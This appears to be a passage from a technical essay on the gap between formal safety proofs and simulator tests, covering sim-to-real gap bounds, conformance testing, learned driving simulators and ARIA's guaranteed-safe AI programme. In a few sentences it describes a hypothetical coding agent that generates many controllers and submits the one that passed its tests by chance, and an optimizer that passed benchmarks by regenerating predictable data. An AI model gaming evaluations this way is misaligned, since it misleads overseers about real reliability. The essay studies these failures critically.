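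The comparison covers only the grid points, and interpolation can produce advice that scores highest at none of them. Suppose "climb" scores 10 at one point and 0 at its neighbour, "descend" scores 0 and 10, and "level off" scores 6 at both. Halfway between, "climb" and "descend" each score 5 and "level off" still scores 6, so the system advises the pilot to level off. For this reason, Jeannin and colleagues describe the comparison in their 2016 article as a thorough test of the table rather than a verification.

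Inclusion can also fail in the rest of the model. The proofs assume that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, that the other aircraft keeps its vertical speed, and that ACAS X has exact values for all positions and speeds. The comparison also ignores scores that the system adds in flight, for instance near the ground. A simulator with turning aircraft and noisy sensors produces runs that the formal model doesn't include, even if every table entry lies in its safe region.

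In their 2015 article, Jeannin and colleagues propose closing the gap in the controller by having the system check its final advice against the safe regions in flight and replace it if necessary. Points between grid entries would then need no separate proof, provided that some safe advice exists. The proof would still rely on its assumptions about the aircraft.

### Measuring the gap

The third route can work even if nobody can read the simulator's code. Suppose the tank simulator has no randomness, and a tester runs it for one step from levels of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.5 metres. Suppose also that the results never differ from the formula by more than 3 centimetres. Every level in this range is within 5 centimetres of a tested level, and this distance is the covering radius, ε.

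The tester still needs a Lipschitz constant for the difference between simulator and formula. If the difference changes by at most 20 centimetres per metre of water level, it can grow by only 1 centimetre between a sampled level and the levels around it. The gap bound is then 4 centimetres, and the tank is safe. At 50 centimetres per metre, the same measurements would give a bound of 5.5 centimetres, which is too large for the proof.

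Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, developed this idea into a general procedure:

1. Choose sample states so that every state lies within ε of one. From each sample, run the mathematical model and the simulator for one step with every possible command.
2. Fit a function of state and command that is at least as large as every measured difference, and keep its highest value as low as possible.
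3. Add *L*·ε, where *L* is the sum of two Lipschitz constants, one for the true difference and one for the fitted function.
4. Let the formal model's next state lie anywhere within the resulting distance of its original prediction, and search for a controller that works in every case.

The distance in step 4 is the simulation-gap function, which can be small where the two models agree and large elsewhere, unlike a single number such as *d*. The team ran the search with a tool that implements the grid method of Reissig and colleagues.

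Denser samples reduce the term *L*·ε but take more computing time. For a pendulum in the simulator PyBullet, the largest gap in angular velocity fell from 0.203 to 0.056 when the covering radius fell from 0.011 to 0.0022.

The 2024 paper claims "100% correctness guarantees", and its theorem holds for every state if the Lipschitz constants are valid. But the simulator's equations are unknown, so the team used samples to estimate the constant for the true difference. Such an estimate misses a sudden change between two samples. If a wheel hits a kerb and the simulated motion jumps, no finite constant is valid.

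Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, replaced the fitted function with a neural network, so that users need not guess the function's shape. They tested the method on a robot that can move in any direction. The network's largest value for one coordinate was 0.11 metres. The Lipschitz terms add about 0.2 metres, mostly because the team allowed the network a Lipschitz constant of 10. The total, about 0.31 metres, is slightly more than the robot can travel in one step. A flexible function can follow the data closely, but the bound has to allow for the larger changes it can make between samples.

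### The TurtleBot's 44 collisions

In one of the 2024 experiments, a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot had to reach a target in the Gazebo simulator without touching obstacles. A controller designed from simple equations hit an obstacle, while one designed with the gap function reached the target in the run that the paper shows.

In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) ran the second controller 1,000 times from one starting state, and it collided 44 times. The earlier method assumed that the same state and command always lead to the same next state. Gazebo adds random effects, so measuring each pair of state and command once doesn't limit what can happen next time.

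The new method runs the simulator 1,000 times for each pair and averages the results. It uses Chebyshev's inequality, which says that an average of *N* independent runs misses the true mean by more than δ with probability at most

M / (δ²N),

where *M* is an upper limit on the variance. The method adds tolerances for this error to the gap function. With a controller designed for the new gap, none of 1,000 runs collided. This is good evidence of an improvement from that starting state, since a collision rate above 0.3 per cent would probably have produced at least one collision.

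The evidence comes from those runs more than from the theorem, which bounds only the expected next state. If the tank's pump delivered 20 centimetres too much or too little, each with probability one half, the expected next level would still be exactly what the original formula predicts, so the expected gap would be zero. But a run that starts at 0.9 metres would have a one in eight chance of rising to 1.85, 2.325 and then 2.5625 metres, overflowing the tank within three steps. For the TurtleBot, the team's limit on the variance allows a typical deviation of about 8 centimetres from the mean in a single step.

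Sangeerth and colleagues conclude that the expected trajectory meets the requirement, and they leave the true trajectory for future work. The expected trajectory is an average, so it can be safe even when individual runs are not. If half the runs hit an obstacle on the left and half hit one on the right, the average path may pass between them.

Some of the paper's numbers also don't match its formulas. It gives a variance limit of 0.007 and tolerances of 0.01 for the two position coordinates. With 1,000 runs, the first failure probability should be 0.007 / (0.01² × 1,000) = 0.07, but the paper gives 0.0028.

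| Quantity | Printed | Recalculated from the stated constants |
|---|---|---|
| First failure probability, each position coordinate | 0.0028 | 0.07 |
| Second failure probability, each position coordinate | 0.0056 | 0.14 |
| Guarantee for position and heading together | 95.95% | About 57% |
| Gap in position | 0.112 m | About 0.022 m |

The printed probabilities for position fit a tolerance of 0.05, and the printed gap fits one of 0.1, so no single correction explains both.

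Even 57 per cent is more than the proof supports. The theorem requires the averages to be accurate for all sampled pairs of state and command together, but the proof applies a Chebyshev bound that holds for only one pair at a time. If each of 100 independent averages has a 7 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is less than 0.1 per cent. The real errors may be much smaller than Chebyshev's inequality allows, but showing that would take a stronger inequality and further assumptions about the noise. The variance limit and the Lipschitz constants are also estimates from data.

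It is also unclear how the team covered the whole state space. The robot's floor measures 4 by 4 metres, and the stated covering radius is 0.017. By volume alone, covering all positions and headings takes at least 4.9 million samples. Running each of the 441 commands 1,000 times from every sample would take more than 2 trillion simulated steps, or about 69 million per second for the reported 8.7 hours on one computer. The team may have used fewer samples because the robot moves in the same way everywhere on a flat floor. That would be sensible, but it relies on an assumption about the simulator that the theorem doesn't contain.

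The TurtleBot moves at no more than 1 metre per second, so it travels at most 0.01 metres in each 0.01-second step. The printed gap, the recalculated gap and the 2024 gap of about 0.063 metres are all larger than that. A worst-case disturbance of that size could push the robot into an obstacle whatever the controller did, so a sound search should find no controller that is certain to reach the target from a distance. Both TurtleBot papers leave out the details of how the team built the controllers, so it is hard to tell why the search found one. A controller designed for larger disturbances probably keeps further away from obstacles, which could explain the 1,000 runs without a collision even if the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold.

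## What tests and proofs show together when their models differ

The TurtleBot that collided 44 times had a controller with a claimed correctness guarantee, and ordinary simulated runs exposed the problem. A proof covers all cases only within its own model, and the tests may use a different one. This limits the argument, often made by people who favour formal methods, that a proof tells us more than tests because it leaves nothing out. Dalrymple, for example, argues in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI systems will find a proof checker harder to cheat than a test suite, because they must prove correctness "for all cases – not just test cases".

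### The evaluation gap

*Reality Is the Final Verifier*, by Krentsel and colleagues, describes a developer or coding agent who revises a program until an evaluator, such as a test suite or proof checker, accepts it. An evaluation gap exists if the evaluator accepts a program that violates the stated requirements in some run that the environment model allows. Tests usually leave this gap because they try only some runs. A sound proof closes it if the requirements and the model stay fixed and the proof checker works correctly.

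Two other gaps remain after a proof. The requirement gap is between the written requirements and what people want, and the model gap is between the environment model and the real world. In one of the paper's examples, an optimizer made a data store about six times faster by replacing the stored data with a seed that could regenerate the benchmark's predictable values. The store passed every correctness test, and a proof that covered only those values would also have succeeded.

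For a single fixed model, a proof gives at least as much assurance as testing. Tests can match it only if they cover every case, which is possible for a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers because it has only 65,536 possible inputs.

The proof closes the evaluation gap for the formal model. If inclusion and the other premises from the previous section hold, it also closes the gap for the simulator, and further test runs can't strengthen the conclusion. If inclusion fails, the proof and the tests are evidence about different models. For example, the tank formula without pump error is provably safe, but a simulator whose pump can deliver 20 centimetres too much can overflow at the third step. A run that shows this overflow is more useful than the proof to someone who relies on the simulator.

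The argument that nobody can certify that the model gap is closed applies to an open, changing world. A saved version of a simulator is neither open nor changing, so a proof of inclusion remains possible, though it would not cover the next release.

### Four possible results

| Result | What follows for the simulator | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Proof succeeds, tests pass | It is safe if the premises hold. Otherwise, the tests only limit its failure rate. | Prove inclusion, or test for steps outside the formal model |
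| Proof succeeds, a test fails | It is unsafe, and at least one premise is false. | Find the first step that the formal model does not allow |
| Proof fails, tests pass | Its safety is undecided. | Refine the abstraction and direct tests at the counterexample |
| A test reproduces the prover's counterexample | It is unsafe, whether or not inclusion holds. | Correct the controller, then repeat both the proof and the tests |

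Even alongside a successful proof, passing tests are weak evidence that the two models agree if they record only whether the tank overflows, because such tests can't detect most disagreements. For example, if the simulated pump always delivers 3 centimetres too much, the tank never overflows, even though no step of the simulation matches the formula.

When a proof succeeds and a test fails, the failing run shows that the simulator can reach a bad state, however many other runs pass. Comparing the run with the formal model step by step can show where the two models differ. In the tank run, the level rises from 0.8 to 1.8, 2.3 and 2.55 metres, but the formula predicts 1.6 metres after the first step, so the models first differ two steps before the overflow. If every step fits the formal model, the error may be in the definition of a bad state or in the prover.

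Someone then has to decide which model is wrong. If real pumps surge like the simulated one, the developers must allow for a larger error in the formal model and attempt a new proof, which may fail. If the surge comes from a bug in the simulator's pump code, they should fix the simulator.

A proof often fails even though tests find no violations, as with the spacecraft docking problem in the competition for neural controllers. The prover may have run out of time, or it may have reported a counterexample that nobody has reproduced. Neither result shows that the system is unsafe in the simulator, and because replay has limits, clean tests don't show that the counterexample is spurious. Engineers can refine the abstraction or try to prove a weaker claim, such as one about a narrower range of starting states.

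Failed proofs also matter for a proposal by Krentsel and colleagues to order evaluators by realism and the resources they need, from a simple analytical model through simulators to the real system. The evaluators that need the fewest resources would reject bad candidates early. A coarse over-approximation is poorly suited to this because it also rejects safe candidates. It is better suited to accepting candidates, provided that inclusion holds.

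Of the four results, only a reproduced counterexample requires no argument about how the models relate. It shows a failure in the simulated model because the simulator has reached one of its own bad states, even if the cause differs from the one in the prover's report. It doesn't show whether the simulator represents the world accurately.

### Looking for steps outside the formal model

Testers can also try to refute inclusion directly by running the simulator and checking whether the formal model allows each step. Suppose the formal tank model allows pump errors of up to 5 centimetres, which is just small enough for the safety proof, while the simulator's errors are equally likely to fall anywhere between −6 and 6 centimetres. One step in six then lies outside the formal model, so the tester will probably notice within a dozen steps. Overflows are much rarer because they require several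 nearly maximal errors in a row. Once the water has settled near its usual level, it is above the rim at only about one step in 2,600.

The search can use an optimizer, instead of random sampling, to look for starting states and disturbances that take the simulator as far as possible from anything the formal model allows. Other tools search for failures in a similar way.

*Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) gives several reasons to compare models instead of only checking a system against its requirement. Engineers often leave part of the specification in plain language or never write it down, and a component from another company may be hard to observe. If the system stays close to a trusted model, some of the trust also extends to behaviour that nobody thought to specify.

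How closely the two have to match depends on the claim. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, distinguish three relations between a model and a target system:

- Reachset conformance requires that every output the target can produce at a given time is one that the model can produce at that time.
- Trace conformance requires that the model can reproduce each of the target's output sequences as a whole.
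- Simulation conformance requires that it can also reproduce the sequence of states behind those outputs.

In one example, a disturbance moves a resting pendulum to an angle of *a* or −*a*, and the pendulum has the same angle one step later. Both angles are possible at both times, so a target that went from *a* to −*a* would satisfy reachset conformance, although the model can't produce that sequence.

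The order of events in a run doesn't matter for a claim such as "the tank never overflows". *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) calls reachset conformance necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties, so trace conformance, which requires inclusion of whole runs, is slightly more than a basic safety proof needs. A claim about order, such as "after an alarm the pump stays off", does need trace conformance. The paper also notes that a finite number of samples can confirm conformance only for those samples.

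Lützow and colleagues use recorded runs to build the formal model as well as to check it. They start from an existing model and calculate the smallest uncertainty ranges that let it reproduce every recording. For the tank, this means calculating the pump error at each recorded step and taking the smallest interval that contains all the errors.

They also derive limits on how often unseen behaviour falls outside the resulting model, without assuming a particular probability distribution. In the tank example, if the 999 recorded errors and the next one are independent draws from the same distribution, the next is no more likely than any of the others to be the largest or the smallest. It therefore has at most a 2 in 1,000 chance of falling outside the recorded range, whereas a proof of inclusion would require a chance of zero.

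### What 1,000 clean runs establish

If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 runs and a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, this is

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

If the failure rate were above about 0.3 per cent, the chance of 1,000 runs without a failure would be less than 5 per cent. Testers who see no failures in 1,000 runs can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. After *n* clean runs the limit is about 3/*n*, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million clean runs.

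The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and come from the distribution of interest. If a tester uses only ten weather settings, a hundred times each, and the weather alone determines whether the controller fails, the tester has ten independent observations and the limit rises to about 26 per cent. Runs drawn from ordinary traffic also give no such limit for unusual traffic arranged by an adversary.

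Selecting a controller by its test results can also make it look more reliable than it is. A controller with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests. If a coding agent produces 100 different controllers of this quality, and each faces its own random tests, the chance that at least one passes is more than 99 per cent. Submitting that one with its clean record would be misleading. Krentsel and colleagues recommend keeping some inputs and evidence out of development for the final evaluation. This solves the problem if the agent can't keep trying until it passes that evaluation too.

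The same arithmetic applies to tests of inclusion. If 1,000 independently sampled steps all fit the formal model, the share of such steps that leave it is probably below 0.3 per cent. But if the share were just under 0.3 per cent, a run of 1,000 independent steps would have only about a 5 per cent chance of staying inside the model. Sampling single steps is therefore a good way to refute inclusion, but it provides only weak evidence for it.

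Checking complete runs is more useful. If 1,000 runs all stay inside a provably safe formal model, the probability that a run leaves it is below about 0.3 per cent, and only a run that leaves it can be unsafe. For a single requirement, this bound is no better than the one from 1,000 test runs without a failure. But it covers every safety property that the prover has established for the formal model, including those the testers never checked.

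### Learned simulators

The discussion so far has treated simulated failures and successes as real. That is harder to justify when the simulator is a neural network that generates video. Chen and Zhu (2026) argue in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* that such networks predict pixels well but often break physical constraints and go wrong when someone intervenes in the scene.

In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) propose that a learned simulator should pass a series of checks before anyone uses its results as evidence of safety.

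| Level | What the simulator's developers have to show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and stays coherent |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different results |
| L2 | The simulator is valid for declared conditions and a declared length of run, and refuses anything else |
| L3 | Testers can tell whether the simulator or the tested policy caused a failure |
| L4 | Within the declared conditions, success in simulation predicts success in reality |

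One reason for these checks is what the paper calls the action-coverage gap. A driving simulator usually learns from recordings of human drivers, who seldom swerve towards a barrier. It therefore has little basis for predicting what happens when a faulty controller does so, even though a safety test depends on that prediction.

The team tested two driving simulators, Vista and Epona, on 400 clips with commanded manoeuvres. Another network estimated the car's path in each generated video.

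| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (Fréchet Video Distance, lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Videos that show the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Videos that end within 3 m of the commanded position | 8% | 28% |
| Longest tested duration with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

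Vista produced the more realistic video but followed commands less well. Both simulators respond to commands, since they matched the manoeuvre more often than the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. Part of the measured distance may come from the estimating network, which is off by 0.77 metres on average even for real video. Still, neither simulator stayed within the error limit long enough to cover an emergency stop from 20 metres per second, which takes about four seconds if the friction coefficient is 0.5.

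Oefinger and colleagues call the ladder an initial proposal. They measured only the two lowest levels and the time limit in L2, and they have not yet shown that the levels are sufficient or in the right order.

A simulator of this kind complicates the four results. If a controller with a proof crashes in generated video, the cause may be a false obstacle that the network generated. Widening the formal model to include every such error would restore inclusion, but the prover could probably no longer prove anything useful. Seeking inclusion only for the conditions in which the simulator has passed its own checks makes more sense.

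### Whether the gap undermines guaranteed-safe AI

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, thinks the framework only moves the difficulty. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says its advocates still have to convince him that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather they spent the time working directly on what could go wrong and why.

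Ammann answers such objections in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*, arguing that a model can be accurate without being exact, for instance if it predicts only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. Modellers can also choose a convenient level of detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation and represented the contact between the ball and the paddle's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot then won 13 of its 29 matches against people, including every match against beginners.

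Ammann acknowledges that nobody has certified an error bound for those springs. The robot shows that a simple model can be good enough to train on, which is a weaker property than being a sound over-approximation. She suggests a runtime monitor that would compare observations with the model's predictions and switch to a backup controller if they diverge.

In a comment on her reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be both feasible and informative, and asks for a demonstration. He likes runtime monitors but thinks they would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. This objection seems mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks whether the model still fits. But it does show that the word "guaranteed" doesn't make this dependence clear.

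Ammann's example from biology shows what a conservative model might look like. To rule out that a virus can infect people, one could check each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also block some useful gene therapies, since over-approximations usually reject some safe cases. But the check is sound only if the list of surface proteins and the model of their interactions are both complete. Hatfield-Dodds thinks proving that DNA is safe for humans is far beyond present biology.

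Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the position paper with Dalrymple and colleagues, replies that his own proposal was more modest. Under it, a DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences on a safety board's approved list. That property is much easier to prove because it concerns which sequences the machine accepts, and the board is left to judge what those sequences do.

In the comments on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro argues that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, since they can design new ones to be verifiable. Another commenter objects that a program can do harm through its surroundings, for example by sending harmless-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. A proof that this never happens would need a model of that server. Good design makes the controller easier to verify, but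 engineers still need a model of its surroundings.

Proofs that cover only a few steps may help more. Ammann describes an arrangement in which a simple backup controller can take over from an advanced one. The prover only has to show repeatedly that the system will remain recoverable for the next two steps. If each step adds an error of one millimetre and enlarges the existing error by 10 per cent, the total exceeds a metre after fifty steps but is only 2.1 millimetres after two. The arrangement still needs a long-term proof for the backup controller and reliable measurements of the current state.

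Proponents also hope to build large models from small ones. According to Lützow and colleagues, recent results show that reachset-conformant models of subsystems can combine into a reachset-conformant model of the whole system. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses such models to check that the reachable sets never touch an unsafe region. But if the evidence for each subsystem is statistical, the risks add up. Ten subsystem models that each fail to cover 0.3 per cent of runs could together fail to cover 3 per cent.

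AI may do much of the work. It is well suited to searching for proofs, because a small, trusted program can check any proof it finds. World models have no comparable checker. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports that 134 of 135 game models written by language models passed a mechanical check, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. A safety proof does not require an exact match, since harmless extra behaviour also counts as a mismatch. When modelling open-ended situations, however, most of the language models left out expected structure, and omissions can make a safety proof false.

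### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's programme is the largest attempt discussed here to put these answers into practice. Ammann's 2026 thesis calls for a common mathematical language in which people and AI systems can combine different kinds of models, for certificates that are much easier to check than to find, and for runtime monitors. It also acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully.

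In the 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple says the agency cancelled the second phase of its machine-learning work because frontier AI had advanced faster than he expected. He thought many of the capabilities ARIA had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway, so the agency put the effort into a broader set of tools instead. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

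The thesis likewise starts with cybersecurity and leaves power grids, transport and medical devices for later. Neither document gives the difficulty of modelling the physical world as the reason, but the new order avoids much of it. The code of a firewall is available in full, so a tool can derive the formal model from it. In an American military research programme, verified software components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel also withstood teams of expert attackers, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew. Success with a firewall would show that AI can reduce the work needed for such proofs, but it would be little evidence of whether anyone can build a sound model of a city's traffic.

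The thesis requires "good reason to trust" that a proof concerns the right system. This matters, for example, to a regulator who receives a company's safety case. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that the prover analysed the same controller file that the company wants to deploy. Zero-knowledge proofs, which the thesis mentions, would let the company demonstrate such facts without revealing the file. Neither technique shows that the formal model includes the behaviour of the simulator in which the company ran its tests. For that, the regulator would need a separate proof relating the two models, or a bound on the gap between them with the evidence for that bound.
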